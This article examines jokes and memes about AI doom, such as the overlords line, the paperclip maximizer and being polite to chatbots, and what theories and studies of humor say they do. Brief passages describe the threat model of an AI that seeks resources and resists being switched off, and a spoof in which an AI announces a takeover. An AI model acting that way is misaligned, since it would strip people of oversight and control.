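# Gallows humor, memes and ironic detachment about AI catastrophe

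## The jokes, and the dispute over what they do

AI doom is the prospect that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Believers and mockers both use the phrase and joke about it. They hail a new robot as an overlord, bring up paperclips, or explain that they say "please" to a chatbot so that it will spare them later. A listener often cannot tell whether the person joking is frightened or thinks the worry is silly. People also disagree about whether the jokes help anyone live with the danger, let them dismiss it, or reach people who would otherwise never hear of it.

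Several companies are trying to build a superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined as an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field. People who worry about this argue that its makers could build it with the wrong goal. Such a system, they argue, would still have reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, because both help with almost any goal, and it would out-plan the people trying to stop it. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risk, has put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.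 Others reject the assumption that such a machine will arrive. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, complains that people in AI safety circles treat its arrival as an article of faith and never explain why they expect it.

### Overlords, paperclips and good manners

The overlords joke was originally about giant space ants, not machines. In "Deep Space Homer", an episode of *The Simpsons* first broadcast on 24 February 1994, the television newsreader Kent Brockman wrongly concludes that the ants are about to conquer the Earth. Without being asked, he sides with them on air, saying, "I, for one, welcome our new insect overlords." He adds that a trusted TV personality could be useful in rounding up other humans to work in the ants' sugar caves.

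The line became a meme, which is a picture, phrase or short video that people copy, alter and pass on, usually as a joke. This one is easy to alter because anybody can replace "insect" with another word. Linguists call this kind of fill-in-the-blank phrase a snowclone. In *Could Watson parse a snowclone?*, Ben Zimmer wrote that contributors to the linguistics blog Language Log had been tracking the overlords version since 2004. He described its use as a sarcastic statement of submission.

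The most famous use of the overlords joke came on 16 February 2011, when Ken Jennings, who had once won 74 games in a row on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, was losing a televised match to Watson, a question-answering computer built by IBM. On his answer screen he wrote, "I, for one, welcome our new computer overlords." Markoff (2011) reported in *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’* that the humans had "surrendered meekly". A day earlier, Salon's *“Jeopardy” confirms our darkest technology fears* (2011) had opened with a joke about robot overlords enslaving the human race, who would first have to get past Jennings. It went on to describe a dark fear, just under the surface of such contests, that our creations could beat us. In a Slate article about his defeat, Jennings called himself and his fellow contestant Brad Rutter the first knowledge-industry workers to lose their jobs to the new "thinking" machines,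 and was sure they would not be the last. He ended with a joke about Watson becoming sentient and working out the nuclear launch codes, which he figured was "years away".

In 2011, part of the fun was the distance between the joke and reality. Zimmer used Jennings's line to argue that Watson did not understand language, because a joke like this would be "entirely opaque" to it. People who thought the danger was nonsense also used the phrase. Hackaday's *Kids Don't Try This at Home Robot Destroys Mankind* (2016), written for electronics hobbyists, asked whether your smartphone would enslave you for downloading the latest Candy Crush game. It contrasted the "inescapable dominance of robot overlords" with what the writer saw as the real trouble, badly automated processes that run amok, sometimes with no way to turn them off. In *I, for One, Welcome Our Shirt-Folding Overlords* (2026), a post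 about home robots and the latest results in mathematics, the comedian Michael Ian Black confessed, with an obscenity, to being badly frightened.

That last description is close to the paperclip story, which was a serious thought experiment before it was a joke. The paperclips first appear in Bostrom's 2003 paper, in a list of ways in which a superintelligence would differ from other technologies. People tend to imagine that a machine mind would want what a person in its position would want, and Bostrom thought this led to many mistakes. A superintelligence might have the service of humanity as its highest goal, with no desire to rebel. It could also have a completely arbitrary goal, "such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and resist any attempt to change it. Later in the paper, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine,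 without any hatred of humans, converts first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom himself spoke of offering a "cartoonish sketch". Readers who know only the meme may be surprised that he thought the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible, because it could protect them from other dangers.

An encyclopedia-style entry, *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), explains that nobody is likely to build a machine that maximizes paperclips, and that the goal has little emotional load, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. The blandness keeps attention on the logical point that a very capable mind can have almost any goal, which philosophers call the orthogonality thesis. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, from a forum where people have argued about AI risk for years, also describes an AI that turns all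 available matter into computer processors to solve the Riemann hypothesis, and another that maximizes smiles by rebuilding human faces. The paperclip is the funniest of the three, probably because the world ends over something as bland as an office supply, and that blandness is also what made it a good example.

So it became a punchline, and people on the forum nicknamed the machine Clippy, after the cartoon paperclip that used to offer help in Microsoft Office. The 2017 browser game *Universal Paperclips* put the player in the machine's place. *Rival Prank* (Harikrishnan, 2023) reported in November 2023 that an Anthropic employee had sent thousands of paper clips in the shape of OpenAI's spiral logo to the rival company's offices, as a dig at its approach to safety. The prank makes sense only to people who already know the argument. In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Venkat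 Arun describes the dystopia accurately, then playfully suggests that a world devoted to paperclips would be "surprisingly rich", given all the steel, energy and interplanetary missions it would need.

The joke about being polite to chatbots is the newest. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and by December a user of the social network X was saying that anyone who skipped "please" and "thank you" had never seen a science fiction film. Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT* calls this a typical running gag, in which people must be nice to the chatbot or they will be toast when the uprising comes. People also have more ordinary reasons for being polite. Nathan Bos, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, types "please" because it marks what follows as a request, which makes it easier for the model to respond. Sherry Turkle, a clinical psychologist at MIT, regards politeness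 to a machine as a form of self-respect. Someone who cites the uprising may just be giving a dramatic reason for a habit.

The polite user and Kent Brockman both try to win a conqueror's favor early. Both jokes need a conqueror who notices loyalty and holds grudges, and Bostrom's machine does neither. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) describes this gap between the popular and scholarly images of AI. Films such as *The Terminator* made a malevolent robot uprising the standard picture, while most serious writers on the subject reject that scenario and stress the danger of AI that is indifferent to people. Two of the three stock jokes therefore introduce newcomers to a danger that most of these writers do not believe in.

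### Who is in danger, and whom the joke is on

Gallows humor is joking about a grave threat by people who are exposed to it. Ridicule is joking that targets the warning or the person giving it. Ironic detachment means speaking of a threat in a tone that leaves unclear whether the speaker believes in it or cares. Readers can usually tell them apart by asking whether the joker faces the danger and whom the joke is on. Any of them can circulate as a meme, because "meme" describes how a joke spreads, whatever its attitude.

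The first question is hard to apply to AI. A condemned man joking on the scaffold is clearly in danger, but people joking about AI are in danger only if the warnings are right, in which case so is everyone else alive. For AI it is more useful to ask whether the joker thinks he is in danger.

After winning $960 at poker, Black told a friend that the money hardly mattered, since in ten or twenty years "we'll all be dead" or the economy will have stopped using it. He ends the post by asking readers to send him their soon-to-be-worthless money. This is gallows humor, largely at his own expense. Jennings's sign-off about the launch codes is ironic detachment, because the sentence doesn't show whether he was really worried or only borrowing from Hollywood. A more difficult case is an April Fool's Day post from 2022 in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of AI doom, announced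 that his institute's new strategy was to help humanity die with dignity. Readers asked whether he meant it. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a post written in reply, said that the announcement might be a joke but that most of the content was serious.

The Candy Crush question in Hackaday is ridicule, and so is a comparison Newport draws. He imagines someone lecturing a bioethics conference on the best fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would demand to know why the speaker expects dinosaurs soon, and without a good answer "they'd laugh you out of the room". The comparison contains a real argument about who owes whom an explanation. That argument could be made without the dinosaur, but the laughter adds a penalty for failing to answer. Newport has also mocked the companies. Moneywise's *What’s ‘doom trolling’* credits him with that term for AI developers who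 solemnly describe the harms their own products will cause while acting helpless to prevent them.

A joke can be both ridicule and gallows humor. *Introducing Deepgeek*, a post on a forum popular with people who worry about AI, announces a chatbot that aligns itself with its users by warning them incessantly that they are doomed. Its fictional training data include 42 exabytes of LessWrong comments and transcripts of Yudkowsky's interviews. The post parodies a product launch and ridicules the way people who warn about AI talk. But where writers on these forums usually note how confident they are, the author wrote "Freaked out". Taken at face value, that makes the post gallows humor too. Readers who share the fear and readers who find it absurd could both forward it to friends, for opposite reasons.

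Some jokes don't fit the scheme because they target the people building the technology. In autumn 2026 atlantamur, a user of a meme-making site, made *AI Laser*, a picture captioned with sarcastic praise for fitting lasers to an AI-controlled vehicle and teaching it to destroy whatever it sees as a threat. This is satire, humor that criticizes a person, institution or belief. *AI confirms plans to take over humanity* (Scribbles, 2026) is probably satire too. In this spoof news item, an AI system admits that it intends to take control of humanity but insists that this is for humanity's own good. It reads like a reversal of Brockman's speech, with the overlord making the announcement.

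### Three claims about what the joking does

The first claim is that joking helps people bear the threat. The psychologist Charlotte Armitage makes the general case in The Irish Times' *Is it any wonder Gen Z has embraced dark, gallows humour?*. She says humor creates distance by reframing a situation, and the sudden drop from fear into absurdity brings relief. Her example is hospital staff, whose grim jokes let them look at unbearable things "without being paralysed by them". She is discussing a generation raised on bad news, whose main worries are climate change and political instability, and she does not mention AI. But some people who worry about AI say much the same. One reader of *Dying with Whimsy*, a LessWrong post about living well with perhaps a few years left, commented that sometimes all they could do was laugh, shrug and go back to work, and that they thought this was an emotionally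 healthy response.

Armitage warns, however, that a person who responds to pain only with dark jokes may be avoiding it, and that constantly seeing such jokes online can make hopelessness seem normal. She also says humor should not replace meaningful action. The LessWrong reader had a related worry, that speaking of doom as if it were nearly certain is counterproductive.

Those who hold the second claim, that joking lets people dismiss the threat, can cite the programmer Robert O'Callahan's *Not Joking About AI* (2025). O'Callahan noticed that he laughed involuntarily whenever he talked about AI, even while saying that it might kill everyone, which he considers a very serious possibility. He guessed that he was afraid of making people uncomfortable or of sounding like a nut. Making his warnings a bit of a joke gave listeners "licence to take them less seriously", and it made him more comfortable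 too. He now often follows the laugh by saying that people should stop laughing about this, but admits that this also sounds a bit jokey.

Black's fear of sounding like a nut was reasonable. When he stopped joking and ranted at his friend for fifteen minutes, the friend said he sounded like a recent convert to a religion. Earnest warnings can fail too, so a fair comparison is between a joke and an earnest warning as people actually receive it, rather than as an ideal listener would, weighing it on its merits.

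O'Callahan's account also shows how close the first two claims are. Both he and Armitage describe a joke that puts some distance between a person and a frightening idea, but she thinks the distance lets people keep looking at the idea, while he suspects it lets them stop. His one observation about himself can't settle which effect is more common.

Dismissal is also not always a loss. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* sets AI doom beside a list of more than 200 public predictions of the end of the world. If the AI warning is also false, people benefit from a joke that helps them ignore it. Research on humor can show whether joking lowers concern, but whether concern should be lower depends on the strength of the case for the danger.

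The third claim is that jokes spread awareness of the threat. The clearest defense of this claim is about films. *The case for Terminator analogies*, an essay in the newsletter Slow Boring, grants that the *Terminator* films treat the subject less well than Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, but argues that most people won't read the book, while the films are full of awesome scenes and so reach people the book doesn't. Applying this argument to jokes is a small further step. Critics reply that the analogy misleads people into thinking the danger comes from killer robots, and that its silliness has put off academics and policymakers. The same objections apply to the overlords joke, but less to the paperclip, because anyone who asks for an explanation of the paperclip gets the actual argument.

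Warnings can also spread without jokes. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and Lichtenberg reports that the post passed 100 million views within days. A very similar resignation post from OpenAI's Jan Leike in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference to timing, above all existing public anger about data centers, and to repetition, which alone can make a claim seem plausible. The laser meme had 73 views after a month. Humor is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for wide reach, though a single pair of posts is little evidence about jokes and warnings in general.

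The three claims mostly concern different outcomes, which humor researchers measure separately, but people argue as if the claims conflicted.

| Outcome | What it refers to | Claim that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | How anxious or hopeless a person feels about the threat | Joking helps people bear it |
| Perceived risk | How likely and how serious a person judges the danger to be | Joking lets people dismiss it |
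| Intention | What a person plans to do about it, such as writing to a politician | Joking lets people dismiss it |
| Action | What the person then does | Joking lets people dismiss it; also the hope that calmer people act better |
| Sharing | Whether the person passes the joke or the warning on | Joking spreads word of it |

A joke can change one of these outcomes without changing the others. Someone already frightened might read Black's post, feel less alone and so less distressed, and forward it, but still think the danger just as great and take no other action. A friend who receives it may never have heard that anyone takes the idea seriously, and may start to wonder. Another friend may see a comedian's name and treat the whole subject as a joke. Each of the three claims is then true of somebody. The claims conflict only when they concern the same outcome in the same sort of person, for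 instance whether less distress leads a worried person to act more or less. Armitage's hospital staff support the view that it leads to more action, though her warning about avoidance supports the opposite view.

Very little research has examined these questions in people hearing jokes about AI. Most of the evidence comes from other dangers, chiefly climate change, nuclear war and disease, and it applies imperfectly to AI. Everybody knew nuclear weapons existed when people joked about them in 1960, and a patient who jokes about cancer has a diagnosis. Audiences for climate satire have mostly heard the scientific warning first and can take the joke as a comment on it. With AI the order is often reversed, because many people saw jokes about robot overlords on television or in memes long before anyone explained to them why AI might be dangerous.

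## What theories of humor predict

Because there are few studies of jokes about AI, theories of humor are another way to infer what the jokes probably do. Each theory proposes a mechanism, and a mechanism that explains jokes about hangings, hurricanes and foreign occupation should have some implications for jokes about AI doom.

An invented example makes the theories easier to compare. Ruth, who thinks the warnings about AI are probably right, hands her colleague Tom a box of paperclips from the office stationery cupboard and says, "Take plenty. In ten years the AI will be making them out of us." Tom uses ChatGPT but has never heard of Bostrom or his paperclip thought experiment.

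### Freud's condemned man

Freud (1927), in *Humour*, used the example of a criminal on his way to the gallows on a Monday, who remarks, "Well, the week's beginning nicely." Freud first explained why a listener enjoys the remark. The listener expects the criminal to show anger, fear or despair, and gets ready to feel the same. When the criminal jokes instead, the listener no longer needs that emotion, and Freud thought the saved effort turned into pleasure.

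It is harder to explain how the man himself manages it. Freud divided the mind into parts, including the ego, which has to deal with the world, and the super-ego, an inner authority that takes over the role of a person's parents. He proposed that the joker shifts mental energy from the ego to the super-ego. To the super-ego, the ego and its troubles look tiny, so it can comfort the ego as a parent comforts a child, by telling it that the dangerous world is "nothing but a game for children". Freud admitted that this looked like a hypothesis made up for the occasion, and he offered no test of it.

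Freud also distinguished humor from calm acceptance. Suppose the condemned man had said that his hanging didn't worry him because the world wouldn't come to an end over it. Freud thought this wise and true but not at all humorous, since it rests on a realistic estimate of how little one man matters. Humor, he wrote, "is not resigned; it is rebellious". Someone who expects AI to cause human extinction can't take comfort in the world going on without them, as the resigned prisoner does, but they can still joke. If Freud was right, people might joke more about extinction than about their own private deaths, because they have fewer other consolations.

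On this theory, Ruth's joke spares her some fear, at least for a moment. Freud's listener has an emotion ready because he knows the man is about to hang. Tom doesn't know of any such danger, so he has no fear ready for the joke to spare him, though he may laugh at the silly picture of people turned into office supplies.

Freud's account of humor, on the reading that better fits his gallows example, implies that joking leaves Ruth's perceived risk about where it was. The condemned man knows that he will hang, and his remark wouldn't be funny if he didn't. The standard English translation describes humor as a "rejection" of the claims of reality, and a person can reject those claims by accepting every fact and refusing to suffer over it. Joan Riviere's 1928 translation has "denial" instead. Freud also wrote that the super-ego in humor is "repudiating reality and serving an illusion", which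 suggests that Ruth might come to believe the danger is smaller.

Freud had little to say about action. He listed humor with intoxication and ecstasy among the ways people avoid suffering, none of which addresses its cause. Unlike his prisoner, Ruth may still have something useful to do.

The essay also covers jokes at other people's expense, in which the joker plays the adult and treats others as children whose troubles only seem large to them. This is a fair description of ridicule, such as Newport's imagined audience laughing at the man with plans for dinosaur fences. The person laughing is belittling someone else's fear and need not have felt any himself.

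### Who would be the occupier?

Freud's prisoner needed no audience for his remark, but the sociologist Antonin Obrdlik was interested in joking among a whole population. In a 1942 article about Czechoslovakia under Nazi occupation, he called gallows humor an index of strength or morale among oppressed peoples. According to a student's *Senior Project* at the University of California, Los Angeles, he claimed that such humor strengthens the morale of the oppressed and undermines that of their oppressors.

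Telling a joke against an occupier is dangerous, so the teller shows trust in the listener, and the listener shows which side he is on by laughing. Enough of these exchanges could show people that they aren't alone. The occupier, who wants people to think him legitimate or at least unbeatable, could also find out that they are laughing at him.

Starek (2009), in *Tschechischer Humor im Untergrund*, gives a Czech joke from a later occupation, after the Soviet-led invasion of August 1968. A listener asks Radio Yerevan, the imaginary station of many Eastern Bloc jokes, whether the Czechoslovak people really called in the Red Army to help them. Yes, the station replies, they asked in 1938 and the request was approved in August 1968. The joke ridicules Moscow's excuse for the invasion, and it depends on people remembering that the country needed help against Germany in 1938.

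Whether such jokes weaken a regime is much less certain. The historian Jonathan Waterlow studied 273 criminal cases against people who told jokes under Stalin. According to The Moscow Times' *'It's Only a Joke, Comrade!'* (2019), he concluded that the jokes were more a way to share hardship, build trust and, in the end, acquiesce than a form of resistance. The joke-tellers found the companionship that Obrdlik described, but it helped them put up with the regime. Court files cover only the people who got caught, though if anything those people were probably more defiant than other joke-tellers.

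Obrdlik's theory requires an oppressor. For AI, the obvious candidate is a future superintelligence, which fits the role badly because it doesn't exist yet and because the machine Bostrom described would have no morale for a joke to undermine. If Ruth is laughing at the machine, she can gain at most the company of people who share the joke.

The companies building AI fit better, because they employ people with consciences and reputations and need the goodwill of customers, recruits and governments. *Having a Sense of Humor as a Virtue*, a philosophy paper, argues that humor can spread contempt and that shared contempt unites people, which makes it a weapon against corrupt or authoritarian leaders. The paper suggests this is one reason authoritarian states so often ban political satire. It extends the point to overbearing employers, citing a woman who lost her job in 2010 after ridiculing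 her boss on Facebook. Satire such as the *AI Laser* meme could work against an AI company in the same way.

But customers choose to use chatbots, whereas an occupying army is imposed on people. Some of the companies' employees also share the fear and tell the same jokes. The Anthropic employee who sent paper clips to OpenAI was mocking a company in the same business as their own. Jokes like that may bind employees to their own firm more than to the public. People who think AI doom is mostly marketing would instead see the companies issuing the warnings as the powerful party that deserves contempt.

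The humor scholar Paul Lewis, cited in the encyclopedia article *Black comedy*, warns that the relief a gallows joke brings also depends on whether the threatened person or someone else tells it. Ruth's line would sound different coming from the head of an AI company, who faces the same danger as Tom but is also helping to create it.

Obrdlik's theory therefore predicts less distress, because fear is easier to bear in company. It gives no reason to expect lower perceived risk, because people who laugh together are confirming to each other that the threat is real. Obrdlik would expect the joking to lead to more resistance, while Waterlow would expect more resignation. Neither explains much about Tom, who is not yet in the group and may not realize it exists.

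### Wrong and harmless at once

Benign violation theory starts from the joke's content and applies to tickling and puns as much as to gallows humor. McGraw and Warren (2010), in *Benign Violations*, proposed that people find something funny when they see it as both a violation and benign at the same time. A violation is anything that threatens a person's sense of how the world ought to be. Tickling is the simplest case, because it is a mock attack.

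"Benign Violations: Making Immoral Behavior Funny" reports tests of three things that can make a violation seem benign. One is a second norm under which the act is acceptable. In one experiment, 73 people read about a man whose father had told him before dying to do whatever he wished with the father's ashes. Some read that the son buried the ashes, and others that he snorted them. Research assistants saw 32% of those who read about the snorting smile or laugh, compared with 8% of those who read about the burial. Among readers who could see the act as both wrong and not wrong, 44% showed amusement, compared with 13% of everyone else.

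A violation can also amuse people who are only weakly committed to the norm it breaks. When students read that a church was raffling off a Hummer SUV to attract members, 92% of those who never went to church were amused, compared with 62% of churchgoers. The two groups were about equally disgusted.

The last is psychological distance, a feeling of being far removed from something. Students plotted two points on a graph, either far apart or close together. Earlier research had found that this creates a vague sense of distance or closeness. Some of the students then read about a man having sex with a dead chicken before cooking it. Of those who had plotted distant points, 73% were amused, compared with 39% of those who had plotted close ones. Nearly equal shares of the two groups were disgusted, 86% and 83%. Only 40 students read that version, so the percentages are imprecise, but other experiments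 in the series found a similar pattern of amusement alongside disgust. If fear works like disgust, which these experiments didn't test, Ruth can find her joke funny and stay just as frightened.

*Too Close for Comfort, or Too Far to Care?* (McGraw, Warren and colleagues, 2012) argued that distance can make a severe violation funnier by making it seem harmless, but can make a mild one less funny because it no longer seems like a violation. In one experiment, 87 students chose whether an accident would be funnier if it had happened yesterday or five years ago. For being hit by a car, 99% chose the older accident, compared with 18% for a stubbed toe. Another experiment used an online exchange in which a woman discovers that she has been donating real money by text message. Students found it funnier to imagine her as a stranger when she had lost $1,880, but as a friend when she had lost $50.

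The team distinguished distance in time, in space, in social ties, and between the imagined and the real. AI doom is about as severe as a violation can get, but for most people it is also in the future, in no particular place, and may never happen, which makes it an easy subject for jokes. Only social distance is missing, because the victims would include the joker's own family. Ruth's wording adds more distance because the paperclips make it absurd. "In ten years the AI will kill you and your children" refers to the same event without the paperclips, and it isn't funny. The same reasoning would help explain why audiences could laugh at *Dr. Strangelove*, Stanley Kubrick's 1964 comedy about nuclear war. It also means that the number of jokes about a danger is poor evidence of how likely the danger is.

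Ordinary AI failures should follow the stubbed-toe pattern. A silly mistake that a chatbot put in your own email this morning should be funnier than one it put in a stranger's email last year.

In *The Rise and Fall of Humor* (2014), Peter McGraw, Lawrence Williams and Caleb Warren measured over 100 days how people responded to jokes about Hurricane Sandy, which hit the eastern United States in October 2012. Amusement rose, peaked and then fell, whereas the idea that comedy is tragedy plus time predicts that the jokes would have kept getting funnier. The researchers concluded that jokes about a tragedy are funniest when people are far enough from it to feel safe but still close enough to feel that something bad happened.

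A hurricane recedes into the past after it hits, while AI catastrophe, if the warnings are right, is getting closer, so the Sandy curve would run in reverse. Someone who thinks superintelligence is pure fantasy sees no violation and finds the overlords joke stale. The jokes should get funnier as the idea begins to seem possible, then stop being funny once the danger feels immediate. This prediction extrapolates a long way from one storm. It also fits poorly with Black, who expects to be dead in ten or twenty years and is badly frightened but still jokes about it, perhaps because ten years is still far enough away.

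McGraw and his colleagues were explaining what makes things funny, and their experiments did not measure what people believe after laughing. Someone may laugh at the paperclip joke because AI doom already feels remote, in which case the laughter reflects low concern rather than causing it. McGraw and Warren did suggest that laughter signals to other people that a violation is okay. A listener with no opinion about AI risk could reasonably take someone's laugh to mean that nobody needs to worry, even if the person laughing did not intend that.

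### Managing the fear and managing the danger

Psychologists who study stress distinguish problem-focused coping, which means acting on the threat, from emotion-focused coping, which means managing the distress it causes. A family whose house may flood can stack sandbags or sit upstairs telling stories with the neighbors, and most would do some of each. Joking is emotion-focused, since it doesn't change the threat.

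*Sanity through Insanity*, a 2024 study of dark humor among US military veterans, describes two ways earlier researchers thought such humor helps. It can lead people to reappraise a situation so that it seems less challenging. It can also build camaraderie among those who share the experience, as Obrdlik thought. If joking makes Ruth feel better by making the danger look smaller, it has lowered her estimate of the risk, but that estimate can stay the same if she feels better because Tom laughed with her.

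It is harder to predict whether people will act more or less once joking has eased their distress. Joking could weaken the motive to act in people driven by fear and make action easier for people paralyzed by it. Someone too frightened to open a letter from a campaign group might do more after a laugh, while someone mildly uneasy might lose the unease that would have led them to write to a politician.

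Researchers have mostly studied dark humor in professions such as medicine, policing and firefighting, where the job requires people to deal with what they joke about. A firefighter who jokes about a fire still has to put it out. Nothing in Ruth's job requires her to do anything about AI, so if the joke satisfies her, she can easily stop there.

She might also reply that she can't do anything about it. For one office worker this is nearly true, so managing her feelings is a sensible choice. But many people acting together could influence governments and companies, and they won't if each of them makes the same choice.

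### "Just a joke"

Two further theories come from research on persuasion, and they are mainly about Tom.

Message discounting is setting a message aside as "just a joke" that need not change one's views. Tom hears the line and recognizes from Ruth's tone that she is joking. People don't normally check jokes for accuracy, so he doesn't ask whether the claim is true. He laughs, takes the paperclips, and thinks the same about AI as before. O'Callahan feared something like this when he noticed that his laugh let listeners take him less seriously. Discounting leaves a listener's opinion unchanged, whereas trivialization makes the problem seem smaller or less urgent, so he ends up less worried than he started. Experimenters have looked for both effects.

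The opposing argument is that getting a joke takes mental work, which leaves the listener less capacity to think up objections. A joke presents something that doesn't fit, and the listener has to find the idea that makes it fit. He pays attention because he wants the pleasure of getting it. A skeptical listener also has less time to prepare a reply to a joke about AI risk than to a lecture on it.

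The paperclip joke is a good case for this argument. To understand it fully, Tom has to work out why an AI would want to make paperclips out of people. The answer is Bostrom's point that a capable machine could pursue a pointless goal without malice. Tom might instead assume that the AI hates people, or he might not bother to work it out. The overlords joke requires no such work, because anyone who has seen a film about robots gets it at once.

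Both theories predict that Tom will raise no objections, either because he is too absorbed to object or because he sees no claim to object to. Counting listeners' objections alone therefore could not distinguish between them. The researcher would also have to ask Tom whether he now thinks the danger is greater, and ideally ask again some weeks later.

Skurka, Eng and Oliver (2022), in *On the Effects and Boundaries of Awe and Humor Appeals*, give reasons to expect only modest effects in either direction. They write that humor draws attention to a message and makes people like its source, but that amusement has no clear tendency to motivate any particular action, whereas fear makes people want to escape and anger makes them want to fight. They cite a 2018 meta-analysis (a study that pools results from many others) in which Walter and colleagues found that humor had small effects on attitudes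 and intentions and none on behavior. Parody, which imitates a known style with exaggeration, was the only type of humor that shifted attitudes (a correlation of .22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and intentions (.14). On that evidence, the spoof product launch in *Introducing Deepgeek* would be more likely to shift attitudes and intentions than Ruth's one-liner, at least among readers familiar with the style of product launches.

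Skurka and colleagues also mention disposition theory, according to which people don't enjoy jokes aimed at someone they like. Jokes against AI companies should therefore amuse the companies' critics and annoy their admirers, and jokes against people who warn of doom should do the reverse. Ruth's joke has no human target, so Tom can enjoy it whatever he thinks of either group.

The theories disagree most clearly about whether Tom's perceived risk rises, falls or stays the same, and about what Ruth does next. In the table, "teller" means someone who already fears AI doom, like Ruth, and "listener" means someone new to the idea, like Tom. Several entries extend a theory beyond what its authors tested.

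| Theory | Distress | Perceived risk | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freud | Teller's falls | Teller's unchanged, on the likelier reading | No clear prediction |
| Obrdlik | Teller's falls, through company | Teller's unchanged or higher | Teller resists more (Waterlow's cases suggest acquiescence) |
| Benign violation | Teller's may persist alongside amusement | Listener's falls, if he takes laughter as an all-clear | No clear prediction |
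| Emotion-focused coping | Teller's falls | Teller's falls through reappraisal, or is unchanged through camaraderie | Teller does more if fear was paralyzing, less if fear was the motive |
| Message discounting | No clear prediction | Listener's unchanged | Listener's unchanged |
| Attention and less counterarguing | No clear prediction | Listener's rises, if he works out the argument | Listener does slightly more at most |
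| **Where they contradict** | Freud expects relief; benign violation theory allows laughter without it | Listener: the last three theories with a prediction give three different answers | Teller: Obrdlik against Waterlow, and fear as motive against fear as paralysis |

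## Studies of dark humor as a way of coping

Most of the theories predict that Ruth will feel better after joking about the paperclips. Psychologists have tested something close to this by showing people horrible pictures and asking them to joke, and other researchers have studied humor during the COVID-19 pandemic and two recent wars. Joking seems to ease distress, usually modestly. The studies provide much less evidence about whether people who feel better then do less about the threat, because hardly any of the researchers looked at what people did.

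### Joking about horrible pictures

Samson and Gross (2012), in *Humour as emotion regulation*, showed 40 people, most of them students at the University of Fribourg, 30 unpleasant pictures of things like corpses, car accidents and dental exams. People first looked at each picture and rated their negative and positive emotions from 0 to 6. When they went through the pictures again, they just looked at ten, tried to find something good-natured to laugh at in another ten, and tried to mock the other ten from a position of superiority. The experimenters gave them examples of both kinds of humor. For a snake with its prey, the good-natured example was "Looks like someone's bitten off more than they can chew," and the mocking one was "Nourishing my future handbag."

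They repeated the experiment with 37 Stanford students. The table gives the average change in people's ratings from the first viewing to the second.

| Change in rating | Looked again | Mocking joke | Good-natured joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion, Fribourg | −0.26 | −0.58 | −0.89 |
| Negative emotion, Stanford | −0.11 | −0.54 | −0.78 |
| Positive emotion, Fribourg | −0.05 | +0.32 | +0.66 |
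| Positive emotion, Stanford | +0.09 | +0.50 | +0.79 |

Samson and Gross concluded that good-natured humor may be an effective way to regulate emotion and that mocking humor may not be. This understates their results for mocking humor, which worked better than simply looking in both groups, though by a smaller margin than good-natured humor. The Stanford students found the two kinds of joke about equally hard to make, so effort alone doesn't explain the difference.

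Ruth's paperclip joke is good-natured, since she is laughing at the absurdity of everyone's position, including her own. These results suggest it should help her more than sneering at the future victims would. But people in the experiment mostly mocked whoever was suffering in the picture. Samson and Gross point out that prisoners of war have described jokes about their guards as a source of mastery in a situation they couldn't control. Mocking the powerful may work differently from mocking the weak, and the experiment didn't compare them, so we don't know how much comfort people get from satire about AI companies.

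In *Humorous Coping and Serious Reappraisal*, Samson, Glassco and colleagues tested whether humor helps more than serious reinterpretation. They had 57 people joke about unpleasant pictures, reinterpret them seriously, or respond naturally. Joking lowered negative emotion more than serious reinterpretation did, both at the time and when people saw the pictures again a week later.

Joking might make people feel better by turning their attention away from a threat, so that they take less of it in. Kugler and Kuhbandner (2015), in *That's not funny!*, checked for this with 63 students, who saw 24 unpleasant and 24 neutral pictures. Each picture came with a humorous caption, a rational one or a plain description. The students rated the unpleasant pictures about 0.6 points less negative on a nine-point scale with humorous captions than with plain descriptions. The rational captions did not clearly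 change that rating, though they calmed people as much as the humorous ones did.

The students then took a surprise memory test. When asked to describe the pictures from memory, they recalled about 5 percentage points fewer of those with humorous captions than of those with plain ones. Rational captions reduced recall by nearly as much. But the students could pick out the unpleasant pictures from among new ones equally well whatever the caption had been. If that carries over to real threats, someone who jokes about AI doom might think of it unprompted a little less often but still know exactly what a news story about it refers to.

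All of these experiments relied on participants' ratings of their own feelings, and the pictures posed no danger to the participants. A student looking at a photograph of a car accident can only try to feel better about it, whereas Ruth is distressed about something she thinks may happen to her.

### COVID-19 memes

During the pandemic, researchers could study people who faced a real threat. *Consuming Memes During the COVID Pandemic* (Myrick, Nabi and Eng, 2022) reports an online experiment with 748 people. According to CloudResearch's *Can Funny Pandemic Memes Help Get You Through COVID-19 Related Stress?*, the experiment took place in December 2020 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

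The team collected popular memes, many of them pictures of animals, and wrote two sets of captions for the same images, one about COVID-19 and one about other topics. One group of participants saw three memes with COVID-19 captions, and another saw three with unrelated captions. A third group saw plain text that gave the general idea of the memes without being funny. Everyone then answered questions about their mood, stress and confidence in coping with the pandemic.

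The memes improved people's mood. Myrick wrote in The Conversation's *Go ahead enjoy your memes they really do help ease pandemic stress* that positive emotion averaged 4.71 on a seven-point scale for people who saw memes and 3.85 for those who didn't. But people who saw memes were no less anxious, no less stressed about COVID-19 and no more confident in coping. Myrick told Penn State's *Viewing memes online increases positive emotions, helps cope with pandemic* that lowering stress about a pandemic would take much more than a few cat memes.

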